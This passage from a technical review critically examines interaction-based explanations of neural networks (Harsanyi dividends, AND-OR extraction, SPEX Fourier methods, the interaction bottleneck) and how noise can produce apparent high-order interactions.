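Condition 2 requires the fully masked input to be relatively uninformative. A black picture is evidence that no dog is present, so revealing patches of furniture could lower the score for "no dog". The condition may also fail for ordinary language. In the invented example "not only good", the average gain falls from 0.47 with one word revealed to −0.13 with two, then rises to 1.8 with all three.

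An unfamiliar mask can make conditions 2 and 3 easier to meet while making the interactions denser. If v(∅) falls by c and no other output changes, every ū(m) with m ≥ 1 rises by c, which flattens the curve. But every dividend also changes by c, as in the comparison of [MASK] with padding. That change would violate condition 1 at the top order unless something offset it, but with M = 9 and ten variables, condition 1 excludes only the set of all ten.

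The argument from occlusion is therefore weaker for language models than for image classifiers, because photographs often show partly hidden objects, such as a dog behind a fence, but people rarely write sentences with words replaced by an end-of-text token.

### Two runs, two lists

Another problem is that the AND-OR method's penalty builds some sparsity into the result. With ten variables, the method has 1,024 adjustable values γ_T.

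In 2024, Chen and colleagues tested whether the search gives stable results. Using BERT models trained to classify film reviews, they ran the extraction twice on the same model and sentence, with different random starting values for γ. They then compared the 100 strongest AND interactions across the two runs, and did the same for the 100 strongest OR interactions.

| Model | Shared AND interactions | Shared OR interactions |
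|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 10.9% | 16.2% |
| BERT-large | 17.8% | 20.9% |

They summarize this as "only 21% overlap", but 21% is the highest of the four figures. With ten variables, two random selections of 100 sets would share about 10%, so the AND result for BERT-base is close to chance. The top 100 probably includes many weak interactions whose ranks change easily, which makes the test harsh. But in their example sentence, even the five strongest interactions differed between runs.

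The penalty is a sum of absolute values of linear expressions in γ, so it is convex, and any local minimum (a solution that no small adjustment can improve) is also a global one. Chen and colleagues therefore can't be quite right to attribute the disagreement between the two runs to local minima. Either both runs found solutions that tie for the lowest penalty, or at least one stopped before reaching the minimum.

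A linear program (a standard method for minimizing such sums exactly) could distinguish these cases and find the smallest and largest value that each interaction takes among the tied solutions. An interaction that stays well above zero in all of them would reflect the masked outputs, while one that can be zero would depend on an arbitrary choice between equally short descriptions. The plain Harsanyi dividends don't have this problem, since each table of outputs gives only one set of them.

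### Extracting what several networks share

Chen and colleagues respond with the joint penalty described earlier, which favors interactions that generalize, meaning they appear in different networks trained for the same task. They also give the networks a common set of γ values and limit how far each network can depart from it.

For one input sentence, 25 of the 50 strongest interactions in BERT-base were also among the 50 strongest in BERT-large under the revised method, compared with 16 under the original. The resulting lists were slightly less sparse. The revised method also increased the overlap between LLaMA and OPT-1.3B, and between two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and VGG-16.

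The procedure makes the results more consistent, but because it favors agreement, that consistency is weak evidence that the networks reason alike. When Chen and colleagues increased the second penalty, which applies to every interaction in every network, sharing fell. A useful control would be to apply the procedure to networks trained for unrelated tasks. If those networks also appeared to share many interactions, the procedure would be creating much of the agreement.

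### Shared interactions in 16 language models

A June 2026 study by Lou and colleagues avoids this circularity by fitting each language model separately with the original sparsity penalty. They selected pairs from 16 models, including some from the Qwen, LLaMA, Gemma and GLM families, and used 20 prompts from financial texts and 20 from Wikipedia. For each prompt, they masked ten words and explained the score for the same next token in both models. They counted an interaction as shared only if it was salient in both models and had the same sign.

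On average, a model had between 2 and 22 shared interactions and between 58 and 78 unshared ones. The shared interactions were stronger, involved fewer words and mostly raised the score of the predicted token. The unshared ones included many positive and negative effects that largely cancelled each other out.

These counts need to be compared with chance. If two models each had 80 salient interactions scattered at random over the 2,046 possible AND and OR sets, they would share about three sets, one or two of them with matching signs. A count of 22 is far above that, but a count of 2 isn't. The true chance level is probably higher, because salient interactions that concentrate in small sets have fewer possible sets to occupy and so overlap more often. A fair comparison would shuffle the interactions within each order.

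The figures of 61% to 77% given earlier for shared interactions in the more advanced models are ratios of net effects:

κ = |sum of shared interactions| / (|sum of shared interactions| + |sum of unshared interactions|),

averaged over prompts. Suppose the shared interactions add up to 3, while the unshared ones consist of +20 and −19. The ratio is then 3/(3 + 1) = 75%, even though the unshared interactions have 13 times the total strength. So κ shows how much of the final score comes from shared interactions, but not how much of the model's response to masking does.

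Lou and colleagues interpret the cancelling interactions as noise. The algebra of the dividend makes this plausible. Suppose the output is off by ε for one masked input that keeps two of ten words. This error changes the dividends of all 256 sets that contain those two words, by +ε or −ε depending on the set's size. On the full input, these changes sum to zero. An irregular response to a single masked input can thus create many high-order interactions that cancel, although the AND-OR fit may rearrange them.

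However, defending the shared interactions this way means giving up much of the original claim. If most of the interactions on a model's list are noise, then at best only the shared minority are basic inference patterns.

There are also reasons to expect some agreement whatever the models compute. For each pair, Lou and colleagues chose a next token that both models ranked highly, which makes matching positive effects more likely. The models were also trained on overlapping text, and one of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B, is a modified LLaMA model. The most important missing control is a second run on each model. The fit uses the same kind of penalty that gave unstable results for BERT, and without knowing how often two runs on the same model agree, it's hard to judge how often runs on different models should.

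### A different basis: parity instead of AND

A description can be short in one set of building blocks and long in another. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use the Fourier transform for functions of on-off variables, whose building blocks are parities. The parity of a set T is +1 if the masked input keeps an even number of its members and −1 if it keeps an odd number. The output is

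v(S) = Σ over all T ⊆ N of (−1)^(|S ∩ T|) F(T),

with coefficients

F(T) = (1/2^n) · Σ over all S ⊆ N of (−1)^(|S ∩ T|) v(S).

For "not good", with outputs of 0.2, −0.4, 2.2 and −1.8, the coefficient of the pair is (0.2 + 0.4 − 2.2 − 1.8)/4 = −0.85. Multiplying it by 4 gives the second difference, −3.4. With more variables, multiplying the coefficient of a set T by (−2)^|T| gives the Banzhaf interaction index of T.

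A simple AND takes many Fourier terms. Let s_i be +1 if variable i is masked and −1 if it is kept. Then (1 − s_i)/2 equals 1 when the variable is present and 0 otherwise, so an AND of k variables is

[(1 − s_1)/2] · [(1 − s_2)/2] · … · [(1 − s_k)/2].

Multiplying this out gives one term for every subset of the k variables, so the AND has 2^k Fourier terms, each with a coefficient of 1/2^k or −1/2^k. The table gives the number of terms for functions of five variables, counting the constant when it isn't zero.

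| Function | AND interactions | OR interactions | Fourier terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 31 | 32 |
| OR | 31 | 1 | 32 |
| Parity | 32 | 32 | 1 |

Parity, one of the exceptions that Ren, Gao and colleagues consider atypical, is the simplest function in the Fourier basis. The dense ten-variable function also becomes sparse in a basis of ORs, where ten interactions, each covering nine of the variables with a weight of 0.1, replace 1,022 dividends. Each function has the same outputs in either basis, so a count of interactions means little unless the basis is specified.

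Kang and colleagues prefer parities because their coefficients are less sensitive to noise. A Fourier coefficient averages over all the masked outputs, so independent errors shrink instead of accumulating. With ten variables and an error of σ in each output, the typical error is σ/32 for every coefficient, compared with 32σ for the tenth-order dividend. An earlier algorithm searched for dividends directly, and they report that it failed in practice because it amplified noise.

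### Scaling to a thousand inputs

SPEX assumes that most Fourier coefficients are close to zero and that the large ones involve few inputs. This lets it find the large coefficients without checking every set of inputs.

1. It chooses masks in a pattern that sorts all the coefficients into 256 groups. The outputs reveal only the sum of each group, but if large coefficients are rare, many groups contain just one.
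2. It repeats the measurements with selected inputs switched between masked and kept. A coefficient changes sign if its set contains an odd number of the switched inputs.
3. The pattern of sign changes identifies the set. SPEX chooses the switches according to an error-correcting code, so it can often identify the set even if noise has flipped some of the signs.
4. It subtracts the coefficients it has found and looks again at the groups that contained more than one.

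SPEX uses three such groupings. For 1,000 inputs, it needs roughly 40,000 of the 2^1000 possible masked versions. Kang and colleagues tested it on film reviews and two question-answering datasets, with DistilBERT and a Llama model. They measured fidelity by R², the share of variation in the model's output that an explanation predicts on new random masks. On long inputs, SPEX improved fidelity by up to about 20% over methods that give each input a single score.

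*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cut the number of model calls about tenfold. The method runs the model on randomly masked inputs and trains gradient-boosted trees, a sum of many small decision trees, to predict its outputs. The proxy's Fourier coefficients can be calculated exactly from the trees, and about 200 of them were enough to match its fidelity. Including the time to fit the trees, the method was about three times as fast as SPEX for DistilBERT and five times as fast for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Lou and colleagues suggest both methods for larger problems, although their own 2026 study was limited to ten words.

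The proxy works because when a set has a large coefficient, its subsets tend to have large coefficients too. On average, if a set had one of the largest coefficients, so did more than 80% of the sets formed by removing one member. The trees did less well on an artificial function built from ten unrelated parities of five inputs each, which lacks this structure. Butler and colleagues call the structure hierarchical and describe it as a property of the language models, but the choice of basis can produce it. A pure three-way AND has equally strong coefficients on all eight subsets of its inputs, so it looks perfectly hierarchical in the Fourier basis, even though its pairs and single variables have dividends of zero.

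### What high fidelity can miss

R² on random masks is a poor test for large ANDs. Suppose a function adds 1 when one particular input is present and 1 more when ten other inputs are all present. A random mask keeps each input with probability one-half, so all ten are present in only one in 1,024 masks. An explanation that ignores the ten-way AND still has an R² of 0.996, but it misses half of the output on the original input. The AND's Fourier expansion has 1,024 coefficients of about 0.001 each, and a list of the strongest 200 would leave out most of them.

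Converting a good Fourier approximation into dividends can also reintroduce the noise problem. The conversion is

I(T) = (−2)^|T| · Σ over all S ⊇ T of F(S),

so an error of 0.01 in the coefficient of a five-variable set becomes an error of 0.32 in its dividend. An explanation can predict randomly masked outputs well and still be wrong about individual high-order ANDs.

Some tests check interactions against information outside the masking experiment. HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, includes human labels for the sentences needed to answer each question. In one example with 128 sentences, SPEX's strongest third-order interaction consisted of exactly the three labeled sentences. Across the dataset, SPEX recovered more of the labeled sentences than two Shapley-style and Banzhaf-style alternatives.

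Butler and colleagues also applied their method to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between word positions. They switched off random subsets of 96 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used the proxy to choose which heads to keep. On history questions they hadn't used to make this choice, the resulting models were more accurate than models whose heads were chosen by scoring each one separately, so the heads' joint effects carried over to new questions. But this doesn't favor parities over ANDs, because the same proxy rewritten in terms of ANDs would make the same predictions and select the same heads.

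## Are high-order interactions strong or weak in trained networks?

Trained networks have strong high-order interactions by one measure and almost none by another, mostly because the two measures define "order" differently. The first defines it as the number of other variables visible when a pair is tested, and the second as the number of variables in the interaction itself. A network can easily have strong high-order interactions in the first sense and weak ones in the second. It is less clear how much of either pattern is noise.

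### The interaction bottleneck

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, average a pair's second difference over all contexts of one size m:

I^(m)(i, j) is the average of v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S) over all S ⊆ N∖{i, j} with |S| = m.

They call this the multi-order interaction and refer to m as its order, although the interacting set always has two variables. Its average over all m from 0 to n − 2 is the Shapley interaction index. To compare context sizes, they calculate a relative strength,

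J^(m) = (the average of |I^(m)(i, j)| over pairs and inputs) / (the same quantity averaged over all context sizes).

The image experiments used AlexNet, VGG-16 and several ResNets on CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet. Each image was divided into 256 patches, with the average color as the baseline. The tabular experiments used networks with five and eight layers on census records with 12 columns and television-news data with 10. J was usually high when fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the other variables were visible, and low at around 50%.

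Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, found the same U-shaped curve in vision transformers, point-cloud networks, and text models such as BERT and XLNet. The curve was present by epoch 10 and persisted to the end of training.

Their explanation starts by writing the output as a sum of pair interactions:

v(N) = v(∅) + Σ over i of [v(i) − v(∅)] + Σ over m and ordered pairs of [(n − m − 1) / (n(n − 1))] · I^(m)(i, j).

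Training changes the weights along the gradient of this output, so each I^(m) contributes part of the change. But I^(m) is an average over C(n − 2, m) contexts. If the gradients from different contexts are independent and average to zero, they largely cancel, and the learning signal is proportional to

F^(m) = [(n − m − 1) / (n(n − 1))] · 1/√C(n − 2, m).

With 12 variables, there is one context at m = 0 and one at m = 10, but 252 at m = 5, so the signal is weakest near the middle.

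The formula fails badly if n is the actual number of image patches. With 256 patches, there are about 10^75 contexts of middle size, and the formula predicts a signal there of about 10^−38 of the signal at m = 0. Deng and colleagues therefore substitute a smaller number n′, arguing that networks learn redundant features. This is reasonable, since contexts that share most of their patches should produce similar gradients. But it makes n′ an adjustable parameter, so the close match between the theoretical and measured curves is weaker evidence than it looks.

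### Dividends that shrink with order

Studies of Harsanyi dividends find a different pattern. Ren, Gao and colleagues plotted the dividends of OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B by order and found that high-order ones were usually close to zero. Those plots show individual dividends, while other studies add up the absolute strengths at each order. The total for an order can be large even when each dividend is small, because some orders contain many more sets than others. Ten variables, for example, form 252 sets of five but only ten sets of one.

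Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning*, used such sums to follow image, text and point-cloud networks through training. Before training, most of the interaction strength was at middle orders. In the first phase, middle- and high-order interactions weakened and low-order ones strengthened. In the second phase, the networks gradually acquired higher-order interactions.

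The second phase began about when the gap between training and test loss started to widen, a common sign of overfitting. However, the study used the widening gap to mark the boundary between the phases, so the timing is partly a matter of definition. Test accuracy was still rising in the second phase, so the networks were also learning useful patterns.

*Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* offers a theory of these phases. It treats training as a regression in which noise gradually declines, and the noise penalizes an interaction of order k in proportion to 2^k. A tenth-order interaction therefore carries 512 times the penalty of a first-order one, so the network learns it later. The predicted distributions match the measured ones well, but the noise level is chosen at each epoch to give the best match, and the interactions to be learned are taken from the finished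 network.

In February 2025, Cheng and colleagues called a distribution "decay-shaped" if most of its strength is at low orders and "spindle-shaped" if it bulges at middle orders. They found that VGG and AlexNet image classifiers started with a spindle, reached a decay shape by the end of normal learning, and added a new spindle when they overfitted. They conclude that interactions that generalize to new data tend to follow the decay shape, while those that don't tend to follow the spindle. They describe this as a general trend that can't be used to classify individual interactions.

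### From context size to order

The two measures are directly related. Recall that the second difference of i and j in a context S is the sum of the dividends I(L ∪ {i, j}) over all L ⊆ S. If S is a random set of m of the other n − 2 variables, the probability that it contains all of L is

C(n − 2 − |L|, m − |L|) / C(n − 2, m) = C(m, |L|) / C(n − 2, |L|).

Averaging over contexts therefore gives

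I^(m)(i, j) = Σ over all L ⊆ N∖{i, j} of [C(m, |L|) / C(n − 2, |L|)] · I(L ∪ {i, j}).

The weight on the pair's own dividend is 1 at every context size m. The weight on a larger set's dividend grows with m and reaches 1 when all the other variables are visible. The table gives I^(m)(i, j) for 12 variables, assuming that the listed dividends are the only nonzero ones for sets containing both i and j.

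| Dividends | m = 0 | m = 2 | m = 5 | m = 8 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pair, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One triple, 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| The set of all 12, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The pair, 1, and ten triples, −0.2 each | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 | −1 |

At m = 10, a simple pair and a 12-way AND give the same value, so a strong interaction in a large context is not enough alone to determine how many variables are interacting.

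The last row has a bottleneck even though no interaction contains more than three variables. The pair's strength is 1 at both ends and 0 in the middle because, as more variables become visible, the triples first cancel the pair's dividend and then outweigh it. This can happen for every pair at once. If all pairs have a dividend of 1, all triples have −0.2 and all other dividends are 0, the output depends only on how many variables are visible. It rises from 0 with none to 11 with six and 22 with all twelve, slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again. Any network whose confidence follows such an S-shaped curve as more of the input becomes visible would show a dip in the middle.

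Triples alone can produce only a straight line for each pair, so they can't explain a curve that drops steeply within the first tenth of the range and then stays low. Only higher-order dividends can produce that shape, and noise also creates such dividends.

At the low end of the curve, m = 0, I^(m) is the pair's Harsanyi dividend. At the high end, m = n − 2, it is the pair's OR interaction with the sign reversed, if the OR formula is applied to the whole output. Both are second-order interactions in the terminology of the dividend studies.

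The experiments also overlap more than their descriptions suggest. On most of their image datasets, Zhang, Lin and colleagues mask feature maps, treating ten of 64 patches as variables and leaving the other 54 visible. When they compute the dividend of two patches, 54 of the 62 other patches (87%) are visible. A strong low-order interaction in their terminology would therefore be a strong large-context interaction in the other. The two kinds of study use different masks and layers, so the numbers aren't comparable, but the findings are consistent.

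### What pure noise would look like

Noise can produce both the U-shaped curve and the spindle. Suppose there are ten variables and the outputs on the masked inputs are independent random errors with standard deviation s, so the network has no structure.

A pair's second difference then has a standard deviation of 2s. I^(m) is the average of C(8, m) such differences that share no outputs, so its standard deviation is 2s/√C(8, m).

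| Context size m | Contexts | Standard deviation of I^(m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 1 | 2.00s |
| 1 or 7 | 8 | 0.71s |
| 2 or 6 | 28 | 0.38s |
| 3 or 5 | 56 | 0.27s |
| 4 | 70 | 0.24s |

Pure noise therefore gives a U-shaped curve whose ends are more than eight times as high as its middle. The theory of the bottleneck has the same square-root law, except that gradients cancel there instead of outputs. A match between the theoretical and measured curves can't show whether the network failed to learn middle-context interactions or the measurement averaged them away.

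The same noise has the opposite effect on the dividends. An order-k dividend has a standard deviation of 2^(k/2)·s, and there are C(10, k) sets of order k, so the summed absolute strength at that order is proportional to C(10, k)·2^(k/2).

| Order k | Sets | Standard deviation of each dividend | Share of total strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.4s | 0.2% |
| 2 | 45 | 2.0s | 1.3% |
| 3 | 120 | 2.8s | 5.0% |
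| 4 | 210 | 4.0s | 12.5% |
| 5 | 252 | 5.7s | 21.2% |
| 6 | 210 | 8.0s | 25.0% |
| 7 | 120 | 11.3s | 20.2% |
| 8 | 45 | 16.0s | 10.7% |
| 9 | 10 | 22.6s | 3.4% |
| 10 | 1 | 32.0s | 0.5% |

This is a spindle shape that peaks at order 6. So for the same random outputs, middle-order interactions look weak by one measure and strong by the other.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues also derive the spindle of an untrained network from noise, but they assume that every dividend has the same variance. The total strength at order k is then proportional to C(10, k), which peaks at order 5. Cheng and colleagues add a parameter to this model that can move the peak, so their fitted curves can't easily distinguish the two kinds of noise. The pair measure could distinguish them, because if the dividends were independent with equal standard deviation, the standard deviation of I^(m) would rise steadily to 16 times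 its starting value at m = 8, without the initial fall seen in the U.

Even small noise can make many high-order interactions count as salient. Suppose the output changes by 5 between the fully masked and the complete input, and each masked output has an error of 0.05, or 1% of that change. Sixth-order dividends then have a standard deviation of 0.4. With a threshold of 2% of the change, or 0.1, about 80% of the 210 sixth-order sets would count as salient from noise alone. The AND-OR method avoids much of this problem with a correction term, which Cheng and colleagues limit to 2% of the average change. The decay shape therefore describes the outputs after the method has removed small irregularities.

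### How sampling changes the curve

With 256 patches, there are too many contexts to average over all of them. Deng and colleagues used 50 images, 200 pairs of nearby patches per image, 13 context sizes and 100 random contexts of each size. Averaging over 100 contexts reduces the noise from 2s to 0.2s, except at the smallest and largest possible sizes, where there is only one context and repeated sampling doesn't help.

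Under this sampling scheme, independent noise would produce two isolated peaks with a flat floor between them, so the strength would be the same at 5% visibility as at 50%. Deng and colleagues describe J as usually high throughout the bottom and top tenths of the range, so independent noise can't fully explain their image results. The ten-column table has at most 70 contexts of any one size. If they drew 100 with replacement, the noise in the middle would be 0.31s instead of 0.24s, and the curve would still be a clear U.

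Resampling the contexts changed the results by less than 5%, and resampling the pairs changed them by less than 10%. The curve is therefore reproducible, but this doesn't rule out noise, because the average size of random noise over 200 pairs is also fairly reproducible.

A more useful check would be to report the average absolute value of the second differences over contexts, alongside the absolute value of their average. For pure noise, the average absolute value is the same at every context size. If it were also the same at every size in a trained network, interactions in mid-sized contexts would be as strong as any others, but their signs would vary from context to context, so calling them "weak" would be misleading. This check needs no extra runs of the network.

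An untrained network would also be a good control. If the U is already there before training, difficulty in learning can't be its cause.

### Evidence that the dividends reflect learning

The dividend studies do include untrained networks, and the results support the studies' findings. Before training, the distribution of interaction strength across orders is a spindle, as expected from noise. It then changes to a decay shape, which noise alone would not explain, since the first three orders together have less than 7% of the total strength in pure noise. Training must therefore have changed how the networks respond to masking.

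BERT-Medium is an exception. It already had mainly very low-order interactions when Cheng and colleagues began training it on film reviews. They suggest that it learned these in its earlier training on a large body of text. This sensible explanation suggests that the starting spindle comes from random weights rather than from the procedure.

Mislabeled examples provide further evidence. Zhang, Lin and colleagues gave 0.17% of the training images a wrong label and compared 100 of these with 100 ordinary images. The networks used interactions of much higher order for the mislabeled images. The network and the masking method were the same for both groups, so the difference must come from how the network handled the images. Memorizing an image could easily create a real high-order interaction, since no general pattern supports the wrong label and the network may need many details of that particular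 image.

Other results are easier to explain by noise. High-order interactions are less similar between training and test images than low-order ones, but noise alone could cause this difference. When Cheng and colleagues added random noise to a trained network's weights, or small adversarial changes to its inputs, the additional interactions formed a spindle, concentrated at middle orders. This doesn't establish that the bulge during overfitting is noise, because real middle-order patterns could have the same distribution.

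Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported a similar split in language models, including versions of Qwen2.5, Llama and Gemma 3, during fine-tuning (further training on a narrower dataset). The interactions that persisted were mostly low-order and raised the score of the target text. Those that disappeared or newly emerged were of higher order, and their positive and negative effects largely cancelled. But they counted an interaction as preserved only if it stayed above the threshold at every step they tracked. A noisy high-order value is likely to fall below the threshold at some point, so this definition itself makes such interactions more likely to be placed in the other groups.

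### Training networks to prefer particular contexts

The best evidence that the pair measure can detect real structure comes from changing it deliberately. Deng and colleagues choose two fractions r_1 < r_2, keep r_1·n random variables to form S_1, and add more to form a larger set S_2 of r_2·n variables. They then calculate

Δu = the average of [v(S_2) − (r_2/r_1) · v(S_1)].

The scaling removes the separate effects of individual variables, whose total grows in proportion to the number of variables kept. This leaves Δu as a constant plus a weighted sum of pair interactions with context sizes up to r_2·n − 2, and the weights peak near r_1·n. One additional loss trains the network to classify inputs correctly from Δu alone. Another discourages the network from using those interactions by making classifications based on Δu as uncertain as possible.

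The losses worked. Networks trained to favor contexts between 30% and 70% had their highest J in that range. Independent noise of constant size always produces the lowest J there, so J is not just a product of noise. The result also shows that networks can learn consistent middle-context interactions, although ordinary training apparently does little to encourage them.

The table shows results for AlexNet on CIFAR-10 and, in the last column, for an eight-layer network on the census data. The loss gap is the difference between test and training loss. The attack changes the inputs slightly in ways chosen to cause errors.

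| Favored contexts | Training loss | Loss gap | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.093 | 0.384 | 86.97% | 44.65% |
| Ordinary training | 0.004 | 0.580 | 88.52% | 39.33% |
| Middle | – | – | 86.65% | 18.10% |
| Large | 0.004 | 0.761 | 88.68% | 2.02% |

Deng and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which large-context interactions help a network fit its training data and small-context ones make it more robust. The robustness results are consistent across both tables, although the differences are much smaller on the television data, where accuracy under attack ranges from about 21% to 30%. The evidence on fitting is less consistent. On Tiny-ImageNet, ordinary networks had a lower training loss than those that favored large contexts (0.016 against 0.027 for AlexNet).

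Networks that favored large contexts also did much better when the visible patches formed one central block than when the same number were scattered across the image. Networks that favored small contexts benefited little or not at all from the central block. This suggests that the losses changed how much the networks relied on the overall arrangement of an image.

However, the losses also change how the networks respond to masked inputs. In the robustness tests, the small-context networks learned to classify inputs with half of their columns masked, which could improve robustness by itself. The large-context networks learned to make uncertain predictions on such inputs. Their poor performance under attack may come from this training rather than from large-context interactions themselves. A fairer comparison would give every network the same amount of training on masked inputs and vary only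 which interactions the loss encourages.
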